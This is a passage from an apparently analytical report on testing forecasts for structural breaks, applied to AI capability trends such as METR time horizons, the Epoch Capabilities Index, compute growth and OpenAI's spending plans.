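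In the Chow test, the analyst re-estimates the coefficients after the suspected break, so the result can reflect a change in the explanatory variables. Giacomini and Rossi avoid this problem by using the same coefficients for the fitted values and the forecasts. They applied their test to Phillips curve forecasts of US inflation and found some evidence of a breakdown, which they linked to the volatility of inflation and to changes in how the Federal Reserve set interest rates.

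A breakdown does not always require a new model. With squared errors, the test also signals a breakdown when random shocks become larger, which widens the margin of error but does not necessarily make the central forecast wrong. *Testing for a Forecast Accuracy Breakdown under Long Memory* (Kreye and Sibbertsen, 2024) makes this point and adapts a later breakdown test to series in which disturbances fade very slowly. It reports a breakdown in forecasts of European electricity prices following the energy crisis that began in 2021, but mixed results for the United States.

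How the forecaster updates the model affects the test. If the fitting period moves forward with each forecast, it soon includes data from after the break. The average loss in the fitting period then rises too, and the difference between it and the average forecast loss shrinks. Perron and Yamamoto (2018) therefore recommend a fixed fitting period for the test, even if the forecaster updates the model in practice. They also show that, with a fixed period, Giacomini and Rossi's test amounts to a test for one change in the average loss at the end of the fitting period. The test is less likely to detect a change that happened much later, and Perron and Yamamoto propose versions that search over dates.

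An average can hide a brief forecast failure. If a model's average squared error is normally 1 but rises to 4 for 6 of the 60 months after the fitting period, the average for all 60 months is only 1.3. Casini (2018), in *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure*, argues that a forecaster would still want to know about such an episode. His test divides the months after the fitting period into short blocks and checks for a large jump in losses between neighbouring blocks. In his simulations, it was better at detecting short episodes, especially those near the end of the record.

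### Testing the response before a policy change

In the previous section's simulated boom, the central bank was wrong about the effect of interest rates, but its corrected forecasts were still accurate. A breakdown test would therefore have detected nothing until the bank changed the rate again. Castle and colleagues propose a test that uses earlier policy shifts to check for this kind of error in advance.

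Their test relies on step indicators, variables that switch between 0 and 1 at a given date. It has two stages:

1. The analyst models the policy variable and looks for dates at which its average shifted. There is one candidate indicator for each date, too many to include at once, so a program tries them in blocks, keeps the significant ones, and then tests those together.
2. The analyst adds the selected indicators to the equation for the outcome, which already includes the policy variable, and tests whether their coefficients are all zero.

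If the response is invariant, the policy variable accounts for the whole effect of the policy shift, and the indicators have no additional explanatory power. In the Phillips curve example, average inflation rose from 2 to 6 per cent, and the intercept of the unemployment equation rose from 7 to 9 once people expected the higher rate. An indicator for the date when policy and expectations changed would have a coefficient of 2 percentage points, showing that the equation was not invariant.

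Castle and colleagues first simulated cases where the response was invariant, running each 10,000 times. With a 1 per cent significance level at both stages, the test wrongly rejected invariance in 0.6 to 1.1 per cent of runs, whether the policy variable was stable, its average shifted or it became less variable. The rates were lowest for series of 50 observations, where the first stage often found no shifts, so there was nothing to test.

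They then simulated series of 100 observations in which policy shifted after the 80th and the response was not invariant. The outcome moved by 2 for each unit of ordinary variation in policy, but by less for each unit of a lasting shift. The table shows how often the test detected this difference in 1,000 runs, again at the 1 per cent level. Shift sizes are in standard deviations of the policy variable, and the last column comes from a test that was given the true date of the shift.

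| Policy shift | Response 50% weaker | 25% weaker | 12.5% weaker | 12.5% weaker, date known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 57% | 13% | 27% |
| 2 | 100% | 99% | 60% | 77% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 82% | 88% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 91% | 93% |

Searching for the date reduces detection only slightly when the policy shift is large, but the test usually misses a slightly weaker response after a small shift. A stricter first stage discards irrelevant indicators, which improves detection after large policy shifts, but it can also discard a small real shift.

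Another trial of the test used 200 artificial observations. The response weakened and policy changed in the first half, and the boom from the earlier example came in the second. The test strongly rejected the bank's model using data from before the boom had any effect. Replacing that model with the correct equation for the period before the boom greatly reduced the later forecast errors but did not remove them, because no test of the old data could have predicted the boom.

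Like other tests for super exogeneity, this one works only if the data include a past policy shift, and passing it is weak evidence that a model will hold up under shifts unlike those in the data. Even a significant indicator may have another explanation, such as an oil shock in the same quarter as the policy shift.

A policy can change while its average stays the same. For example, a central bank might react more strongly to inflation in both directions without raising or lowering interest rates on average. Step indicators are poorly suited to detecting such a change. Castle and colleagues suggest multiplying each indicator by the policy variable, so that the regression can detect a change in slope at any date. In their artificial data, this method correctly located a temporary change in the effect of interest rates between the 90th and 100th observations, although the change was barely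 visible on a chart.

### How long detection takes

Even a well-designed test has to wait for evidence. In the invented example from the start of the report, an index that had doubled every 7 months slows to doubling every 14. Suppose that monthly readings scatter around the trend line with a standard deviation of half a doubling, so that many are about 40 per cent above it or 30 per cent below. After $t$ months, the average gap between the old line and the new one is

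$$\frac{t}{7} - \frac{t}{14} = \frac{t}{14}\ \text{doublings}$$

The gap takes 14 months to reach two standard deviations, which equal one doubling, so by then a forecast from the old line is twice as high as the new trend.

A single reading may fall two standard deviations below the old trend line sooner. If the scatter is independent and normally distributed, the chance of at least one such reading in the first eight months after the slowdown is 57 per cent. But the chance is 17 per cent in any eight months without a slowdown, so a forecaster who acts on the first low reading will often be wrong.

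Without scatter, the cumulative sum described earlier reaches its threshold of 5 in month 12, or a threshold of 4 in month 11. Better statistics can shorten the wait only so far. Even a forecaster who knew the old line exactly and the month in which growth slowed would need eight monthly readings for the estimated slowdown to reach two standard errors on average, and would still have about an even chance of missing it at that threshold.

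The wait depends on how severe and sudden the slowdown is and how much the readings scatter:

| What happens to growth | Scatter, in doublings | Months until the gap is two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time rises to 14 months | 0.5 | 14 |
| Doubling time rises to 14 months | 0.25 | 7 |
| Doubling time rises to 10.5 months | 0.5 | 21 |
| Growth stops | 0.5 | 7 |
| Growth rate falls evenly over 28 months to the 14-month doubling rate | 0.5 | 28 |

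These figures assume that the forecaster keeps comparing new readings with the original line. Refitting the line every month pulls it towards the new data. With 36 months of data from before the slowdown, the gap from the refitted line 14 months into the slowdown would be only about one standard deviation, half the gap from the original line. A forecaster can refit the line to make new forecasts but should keep the old one for monitoring.

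### What defeats the tests

The usual thresholds are approximations that hold for long series, so they are less reliable for short ones. Even with Hansen's GDP record of about 200 quarters, simulating the threshold raised the p-value from 0.008 to 0.106. A record can also contain less information than its length suggests. If 80 per cent of each month's deviation from the average carries over to the next, 60 monthly readings estimate that average only about as precisely as seven independent ones.

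Forecasters care most about recent breaks, which are also the hardest to detect. The Quandt–Andrews test usually leaves out the first and last 15 per cent of possible dates, so in a five-year monthly record it excludes any break in the last nine months. Andrews later designed a test for breaks near the end of a record. The analyst calculates a statistic for the final few observations, does the same for every earlier run of the same length, and counts how often the earlier values are at least as large.

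Hansen applied this test to the last three years of his GDP data, using two versions of it and forecasts from one to eight quarters ahead. Only one of the 16 p-values was below 0.05, about as many as chance would produce, and he saw no evidence of a recent break. But with only 12 observations in those three years, the test could have missed a moderate break.

Gradual change takes longer to detect than a sudden break, as the last row of the table above shows. It also does not fit the usual tests, which are designed to detect abrupt changes. A test may eventually find a break in a series that has been slowing for years, but the estimated date will be wherever a sudden change fits best. An analyst who looks for an event at that date to explain the slowdown may be misled.

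A change in measurement can look exactly like a change in the outcome. If a new version of the index reads 30 per cent lower, the series drops by about half a doubling, the same as seven months of the slowdown in the example. None of these tests can distinguish the two from the series alone. If the old and new versions overlap for a while, the analyst can estimate the difference between them and remove it before testing.

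An analyst who chooses a break date after seeing the data can't treat it as known in advance. Economists often suspect a break in growth around the oil shock of 1973–74, for example, partly because they know that growth slowed afterwards. Someone who sees a bend in a chart and applies a Chow test there has already searched the data by eye. For a single coefficient, a statistic of 10 would be significant at the 1 per cent level if the date were known in advance, but it falls short of the Quandt–Andrews threshold for that level, which is 12.16. The analyst should use the higher threshold, choose the date from information unrelated to the outcome, or write down the suspected change and test it only on data that arrive later.

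## AI capability forecasts when compute growth slows

Tests for a structural break need data from after the break, but a forecaster who has reason to expect an input's growth to slow can estimate the effect on the outcome beforehand. Whitfill and colleagues did this for AI in November 2025. In their model, growth in METR's time horizon is proportional to growth in the compute developers use for research and development. When they applied the model to OpenAI's spending plans at the time, it projected some milestones years later than the trend did.

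The model may be wrong about how much slower compute growth would slow AI progress, because AI systems could take over enough of the research to keep progress going without more compute. The compute growth it assumes is also uncertain, because OpenAI has since changed its plans several times.

### From compute to time horizon

In the model, the time horizon depends on training compute and on the quality of the algorithms:

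$$Y = F(AC)$$

Here $Y$ is the horizon at 50 per cent reliability, $C$ is training compute and $A$ is algorithmic efficiency. When $A$ doubles, developers need half as much training compute to get the same result. Researchers call the product $AC$ effective compute.

A second equation describes how algorithms improve:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

$E$ is experimental compute, which researchers use to try out ideas before a full training run. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much faster discoveries come with more experiments, and $\beta$ measures how much harder further improvements become as the algorithms get better. The form comes from a 1995 model of economic growth by Charles Jones, in which the input was researchers. Whitfill and colleagues replace researchers with compute because they assume compute is the main limit on progress.

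Dividing both sides by $A$ shows that the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is proportional to $A^{-\beta}E^{\lambda}$. More experiments push this rate up, and past progress pulls it down. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate $g_E$, the two effects eventually cancel and algorithmic efficiency grows at

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_E$$

Algorithms improve at a steady rate when extra experiments just offset the growing difficulty of finding new improvements. If algorithms improve faster than this for a while, the difficulty rises faster than the extra experiments can offset, and progress slows to the steady rate. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that half of any gap between the actual and steady rates closes within months at recent rates of compute growth, and takes slightly longer to close after a slowdown.

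The last step assumes that training and experiments keep constant shares of total R&D compute, so that both grow at its rate $g$. If $\gamma$ is the elasticity of the horizon with respect to effective compute, the horizon grows at

$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g$$

This is again an elasticity multiplied by an input's growth rate. A compute slowdown affects the horizon directly through smaller training runs and indirectly through fewer experiments.

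The researchers estimate $\gamma$ at about 0.45, and an earlier estimate for OpenAI puts $\lambda/\beta$ at about 0.95. Together these give an overall elasticity of 0.89, so doubling R&D compute would lengthen the horizon by about 85 per cent. OpenAI's R&D compute and the horizons of its models grew at almost the same rate from 2018 to 2025, which suggests an elasticity near 1. These estimates imply that nearly half of the growth in horizons comes from better algorithms.

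### The check on Llama and Qwen

The proportional result requires $\gamma$ to stay constant as compute grows. OpenAI's record is weak evidence for this, because compute, algorithms and horizons all rose steadily together. Whitfill and colleagues therefore compared models that differ in training compute but share the same algorithms. They used two model families that each come in several sizes, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. If $\gamma$ is constant, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in both families.

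They inferred horizons from results on other benchmarks, except for Llama, which they ran on METR's own tasks, less carefully than METR usually does. This gave 30 data points. They fitted one slope to all the data, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The slope explained 90.6 per cent of the variation that remained after accounting for the starting levels (R² = 0.906).

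The points levelled off at the top of the range, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the largest model with little data for its size. To adjust for this, the researchers replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have trained a model to predict text equally well. This raised the R² to 0.949.

A straight line that holds over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute is useful evidence, though the researchers do not consider two families decisive. The check also covers only the first equation, so it does not test whether algorithms improve in step with experimental compute, an assumption that accounts for nearly half of the predicted effect of a slowdown. The data also leave the pace of algorithmic progress uncertain. The researchers estimate that efficiency grew 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from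 about 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

### Why harder milestones slip further

Whitfill and colleagues made their forecasts by dividing the past growth rate of OpenAI's horizons by the past growth rate of its compute, then multiplying by the planned growth rate of compute. They took the plan up to 2030 from a report in The Information and assumed that compute would keep growing at its 2029–30 rate afterwards. They also assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep growing as it had since 2018. Under these assumptions, compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and then slows.

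If compute growth slows, the forecast date for a one-month horizon at 50 per cent reliability moves from 2029 to 2033. At 80 per cent reliability, the same horizon arrives seven years later than the trend implies. The researchers describe the scenario as mainly illustrative.

The difference between the two delays follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose horizon growth falls from $\mu$ to $\mu'$ on a single date $T$. A milestone that the old trend would have reached at a later date $t$ slips by

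$$\text{delay} = (t - T)\left(\frac{\mu}{\mu'} - 1\right)$$

Any progress still needed when growth slows on date $T$ happens at the slower rate, and a harder milestone requires more of it. A model's horizon at 80 per cent reliability is shorter than its horizon at 50 per cent, so it reaches a length of one month at a later date on the trend, and more of its growth happens after $T$.

| Due on the old trend | Delay if growth halves | Delay if growth falls to a quarter |
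|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | None | None |
| 6 months after it | 6 months | 1.5 years |
| 16 months after it | 1.3 years | 4 years |
| 28 months after it | 2.3 years | 7 years |

The last column reproduces the published delays of four and seven years, so two milestones that were one year apart on the old trend end up four years apart.

### Changing the assumptions

Whitfill and colleagues also modelled algorithmic progress as depending on human researchers as well as experiments. They gave labour about two thirds of the weight and assumed OpenAI's staff would keep growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. The difference is small because staff numbers grew much more slowly than compute, so they account for little of the past progress. If OpenAI's hiring slowed along with compute growth, the reduction would again be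 close to 50 per cent.

Another version treats the levelling off in the Llama and Qwen data as real, so each increase in compute adds less to the horizon. This raises the R² to 0.972 and makes the forecasts much later. The slowdown delays a one-week horizon at 50 per cent reliability by seven years, compared with two in the main version, because reaching it takes more compute and more of that compute must be added after growth slows. If returns to compute are instead increasing, the main version overstates the delays.

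Constant past growth is also an assumption. Horizons have grown faster since 2024, and if compute growth did not also speed up, either the response of horizons to compute has changed or something outside the model contributed. The direction of causation is also uncertain, as it is with production and costs, because companies with better models can raise more money for compute.

OpenAI's compute is also a narrow measure of the input, because METR's trend follows the best models from any developer. If one company slowed down, another might take the lead without the trend slowing.

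### Whether better algorithms need more compute

In the second equation, compute matters because researchers need experiments to find improvements. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that compute also matters because some improvements are worth much more in large training runs than in small ones.

In an earlier study, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for this gain by removing innovations from a small model and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most innovations saved less than half of the compute. Even after adding estimates from other studies for the innovations they could not test, they explained less than a 100-fold gain.

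More of the gain appeared at larger scales. The most important innovation of the period was the transformer, the neural network design behind current language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. A transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. The researchers extrapolated these results to the training runs of 2023 and estimated an early transformer's advantage at 352-fold. They attribute another 3.7-fold gain to a better balance between model size and training data, which also matters more at large scales, and 2.6-fold to innovations that help equally at any scale. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, and the two innovations that depend on scale account for 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale.

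Measured algorithmic progress can continue for years after a discovery simply because developers keep buying more compute. The measured rate also depends heavily on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of growing transformers with one later improvement gains about 63 per cent a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but has a constant twofold advantage when compared with ordinary transformers.

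The researchers' largest models had only 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, so the figures for 2023 are a long extrapolation. The two innovations still accounted for most of the gain when the researchers varied the key difference in scaling by 25 per cent in either direction. They did not run experiments on training data, and their study stops in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length. The result is therefore stronger evidence about the past trend than about current methods.

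If current methods behave the same way, some algorithmic progress would slow as soon as training compute did, without the delay of months in Whitfill and colleagues' model. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate this by comparing two formulas for capability, where $T$ now stands for training compute:

$$A \cdot T \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min(A, T)\cdot T$$

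Suppose $A$ and $T$ are both 100, so that each formula gives 10,000. If $A$ rises to 1,000 and compute stays the same, the first formula gives 100,000. The second still gives 10,000, because developers lack the compute to use the better algorithms.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that the historical pattern might not last, because developers may have looked for algorithms that suit large training runs in the expectation of ever more compute. If they expected a long shortage, they would have reason to look for ones that suit small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. This is the Lucas critique applied to researchers instead of firms and households. The delay caused by a lasting slowdown could therefore be shorter than the historical pattern implies.

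A limit on compute may also hinder the discovery of algorithmic innovations less than their use. Gundlach and colleagues worry that innovations helpful only at scale will look unimpressive in small trials. But *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), which sorts innovations by whether their benefits depend on compute, notes that researchers may often identify the compute-dependent ones in smaller experiments first. Whether the benefits of better algorithms depend on scale remains an open question for recent models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, assumes in its main estimates that better algorithms help equally at every scale and leaves scale-dependent gains to future work.

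### When AI systems do the research

The most serious objection to the forecasts is that AI systems could speed up AI research. Better models could find better algorithms, which would produce still better models without any more compute. Whitfill and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the compute available for experiments limits progress, and they say their model holds only until such a software feedback loop takes over.

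Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong the loop would have to be. They multiply three quantities:

1. The growth of algorithmic efficiency for each unit of growth in research effort. They set this to 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
2. The proportional increase in research effort when a model gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They have almost no direct evidence for this.
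3. The number of index points gained for each unit increase in the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, about 6.5.

If the product is greater than 1, progress accelerates even when compute and staff stop growing. This requires each index point to increase research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, but the actual increase is unknown.

For a rough comparison, Cunningham and colleagues used the 16-point gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, to its later Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive, which works out to a compounded productivity gain of 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the loop appears to be below the threshold.

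A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. If its strength is $s$, meaning the product of the three quantities, their model implies that in the steady state

$$\text{growth of effective compute} = \frac{\text{growth without the loop}}{1 - s}$$

At the current gain of 9 per cent in research effort for each index point, $s$ is about 0.56 and the loop makes growth 2.3 times as fast. If the growth of compute and staff halves and the loop's strength stays constant, the resulting growth also halves. A strengthening loop could offset this without reaching the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. If $s$ rose to 0.78, the multiplier would double to 4.5 and cancel the halving. This would take a gain of about 12 per cent for each index point, compared with 15 per cent for self-sustaining acceleration.

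Cunningham and colleagues believe the loop is getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, did better than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. These are the companies' own figures, and more code or better individual decisions may not speed up progress by the same amount.

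By contrast, METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent improvement, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run.

Much depends on whether extra research labour can make up for running fewer experiments. If every idea needs a large test run, thousands of AI researchers will mostly wait for compute, and Whitfill and colleagues' assumption is roughly correct. If AI systems can choose experiments well or learn enough from small ones, the assumption fails. Cunningham and colleagues cite an attempt by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu to measure how well labour can replace experiments, based on the behaviour of AI companies, but the results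 were inconclusive.

The feedback may also be limited to work that computers can check easily, such as programming and mathematics. METR measures horizons mainly on software tasks, so horizons could keep growing quickly after a compute slowdown even if other abilities did not.

### How long new computing capacity takes to build

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that compute growth would slow because larger projects take longer to complete. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase in compute at once, since they do not know whether it will be profitable. They will probably pay for smaller increases and wait to see the returns from each, which takes longer as the projects get bigger.

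| Main constraint | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

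Epoch's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and this stock of compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, the compute would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this until about 2035. Growing from $15 billion to a trillion takes less than two tenfold increases, so the delay would be less than two years if the added lead time counted only once. Epoch's delay is about five years because the extra waits accumulate from one round of investment to the next.

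xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, though such projects normally take one to two years. Better evidence about the economic value of new models could also let investors commit before they see returns. Epoch acknowledges that the effect might be half as large as it estimates, but still expects a slowdown.

The slowdown had not appeared in worldwide totals by mid-2026. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that global AI computing capacity was still growing about 3.3-fold a year. They also report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

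When growth in its total compute slows, a company can keep its training compute growing quickly for a while by moving compute from experiments to training. Epoch expected such shifts to sustain fivefold annual growth in training compute for another year or two. In Whitfill and colleagues' equations, raising the share of R&D compute that goes to training from 10 to 20 per cent has the same effect on the horizon as a 35 per cent increase in total R&D compute. A company can double this share only a few times before it runs short of compute for experiments.

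### OpenAI's changing plans

OpenAI's plans have changed considerably since Whitfill and colleagues used them in their forecasts. A headline in The Information put the computing cost of the plan they used at $350 billion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later spoke of $1.4 trillion in commitments, without a clear timetable. In February 2026, the target was about $600 billion, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI expects $600 bn in compute spending through 2030 ahead of IPO* (2026).

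In July, Hess (2026) described the next reported increase in OpenAI's compute spending, from US$600 billion to US$750 billion, which OODAloop (2026) attributes to new agreements with cloud companies. In September, Stan (2026) described a still higher figure, $856 billion, from a July presentation to investors.

| Reported in | Planned spending through 2030 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | Total compute |
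| July 2026 | About $750 billion | Computing power |
| September 2026, from a July presentation | $856 billion | Computing resources and infrastructure |
| December 2026 | About $750 billion | Compute |

The $856 billion may not be a further increase, because the presentation dates from the same month as the $750 billion figure, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* says the amount covers infrastructure as well as computing resources. The December figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report, which Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026) relays with hostile commentary.

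Higher spending shortens the projected delays, and shortens them more when compute is growing slowly. Suppose OpenAI's compute doubles every 7 months before the slowdown and every 28 months after it. If the company spent 25 per cent more than planned every year, as in the change from $600 billion to $750 billion, it would reach any given level of compute about 2 months sooner in the fast period and 9 months sooner in the slow one. With a 43 per cent increase, as in the change to $856 billion, it would do so about 4 months sooner in the fast period and 14 months sooner in the slow one, which would cut a four-year delay to nearly three years.

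Starting from $350 billion makes a bigger difference. If that figure covered the same things as the $750 billion and spending rose in proportion every year, a milestone in the slow period would come about two and a half years sooner, eliminating most of the four-year delay.

But the forecasts depend on R&D compute, and the reported spending totals also include the cost of running models for customers. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for running models and $1 billion for research compute, which the company paid for over several years. Business Standard reports that the cost of running models then rose fourfold in 2025. If the extra spending goes mainly to running models for customers, the delays will hardly change.

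The totals also don't show when the money is spent. Both hypothetical paths below add up to $856 billion. The last column assumes that a dollar buys 35 per cent more computation each year, that R&D keeps the same share of spending, and that horizons grow as fast as compute.

| Spending, $ billion | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Growth in 2030 | Horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
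| Early increase | 80 | 140 | 190 | 216 | 230 | 6% | 23 months |
| Late increase | 60 | 100 | 156 | 230 | 310 | 35% | 14 months |

Whitfill and colleagues extend the final year's growth rate indefinitely, so a difference in that rate would affect every milestone after 2030. A revision that moves spending earlier could raise total spending but lower the final year's growth rate, which would delay the most distant milestones.

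It is also unclear whether OpenAI can afford the plan. Tom's Hardware reports that the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March 2026 could run out in 2028. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's forecast of its 2026 cash burn rose from about $8 billion in early 2025 to $17 billion that autumn and $25 billion in early 2026. By December the forecast had reached $45 billion, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

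Signed contracts do not guarantee that compute will keep growing at the same rate. *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026), an article on a German investment website, reports more than $730 billion in promises to cloud and chip companies. Many of these amounts are upper limits on contracts that last five to eight years.

OpenAI's spending also depends on how well its models sell. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Compute Spend Could Hit $600 Billion by 2030* reports that the company designed the February plan to follow expected revenue more closely. The Wall Street Journal reports that annualized revenue stayed at about $50 billion from the end of September to the end of November, nearly 20 per cent below the internal target, after customers received GPT-6.2 coolly. The compute available for later models can therefore fall after a disappointing model or rise after a successful one. Whitfill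 and colleagues' forecasts are conditional on a fixed compute path and leave out this feedback. The feedback widens the range of an unconditional forecast at both ends, because slow progress and slow compute growth are likely to occur together.

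## Whether AI capability trends have already broken

AI progress appears to have sped up in 2024 on two widely used measures, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index. If it did, a line fitted to the whole record gives forecasts that are too low. A line fitted to recent years alone does better, but only while the cause of the faster pace lasts. Estimates of the speed-up vary widely with the start date the analyst chooses, and some of the apparent speed-up may come from changes in how researchers measure capability.

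### Where the trend line starts

In January 2026, METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks, and reused its older estimates for models from before 2023. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times for the horizon at 50 per cent reliability, which differ only in how far back the data go. The last two columns show what each implies.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time to grow 32-fold |
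|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold | 2.7 years |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold | 1.8 years |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17-fold | 1.2 years |

Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in the January estimates, had a horizon of 320 minutes. A 32-fold increase would bring that to about 170 hours. A trend line fitted to data from 2024 onward would reach that level a year and a half sooner than one fitted to data from 2019 onward.

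The line that begins in 2024 is so steep partly because it leaves out a flat stretch in 2023 and covers only the rise that followed. In METR's new estimates, GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version and 3.6 minutes for the November version.

Moving the starting date by a few weeks can change the estimated doubling time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, and OpenAI's o3, from seven weeks later in April, had one of 121 minutes. The horizon doubled every 113 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, but every 158 days from o3 to Opus 4.5. Fitting a line through many models reduces this problem, but few models have advanced the record since 2024.

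METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which excludes the long-run figure of 196.5 days. METR gives no interval for the period since 2024. Later data have barely changed the long-run and post-2023 estimates. Poleg's *Data Dashboard*, which covers models up to April 2026, lists METR's fitted doubling times as about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023.

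### Epoch's breakpoint in April 2024

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimated when the trend changed. From 149 models dated December 2021 to December 2025, it kept the 17 that set a new record on the index and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. It tried 5,000 dates for the breakpoint, leaving out the first and last tenth of the period, and 8 April 2024 gave the smallest squared errors.

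The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it. The rate therefore increased by about 85 per cent, though Epoch's summary gives 90. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so 15.5 points is a little more than three quarters of the gap between those two models.

The researchers tested the result by repeating the analysis on resampled data. The 90 per cent intervals were March 2023 to August 2024 for the breakpoint and 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up. The researchers also compared the two-line fit with a single line, using two standard scores that penalize extra parameters. The two-line fit scored better in about 90 per cent of samples on one score and 80 per cent on the other.

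The published scores imply an F statistic of about 10 for the change in slope. This is below the 1 per cent Quandt–Andrews threshold, which is unreliable with only 17 data points. The result is fair evidence that progress sped up, but it is weak evidence of when the change happened.

Epoch had also not tested whether a smoothly accelerating curve would fit as well as a sudden break. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests this by comparing eight curve shapes on four measures. The researchers fitted each curve to the early part of a record, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. This method favours curves that forecast well, whereas a test of fit can favour curves that only match past data.

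Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the Epoch index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best forecasts came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, and another to all other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch could not settle on a growth rate. The broad result was the same under four ways of preparing the data, including one that stops more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

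The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, a setting that developers have not focused on in recent training. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone undetected.

The index has not returned to its old pace. In September 2026, Epoch put growth since September 2024 at 14 points a year. Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's data, shows a top score of 174 in November 2026, 24 points above GPT-5, which came out 15 months earlier. That is about 19 points a year, but it includes a November jump that may be a one-off.

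### Several curves through the same points

A forecaster who accepts that progress sped up must still decide whether it is now steady or still accelerating. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted on LessWrong in February 2026, found that METR's results are not enough to tell which.

METR first estimates a horizon for each model from its successes and failures, then fits a line to the horizons. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* does both at once with a method from educational testing, which gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty. Longer tasks are harder on average, but two tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty.

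The reanalysis then compares four shapes for the growth of ability. Linear growth implies a constant doubling time for the horizon, estimated at 4.3 months. Under quadratic growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking. Power-law growth can accelerate or slow down, and it accelerates when fitted to the data. In the saturating shape, ability levels off. All four predicted held-out results about equally well, but their forecasts differ.

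| Shape | One-month tasks at 50% success | 95% range | 125-year tasks at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 |
| Saturating | Almost never | | Almost never |

The choice between a linear and a quadratic trend moves the one-month milestone by ten months and the 125-year milestone by more than two and a half years. Each range holds only if its own trend shape is right, so none covers the full uncertainty. The ranges are also too narrow because the analysis treats the human time for each task as exactly known. An attempt to fit a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date failed because the estimated date hardly moved from where the author's prior assumptions had put it.

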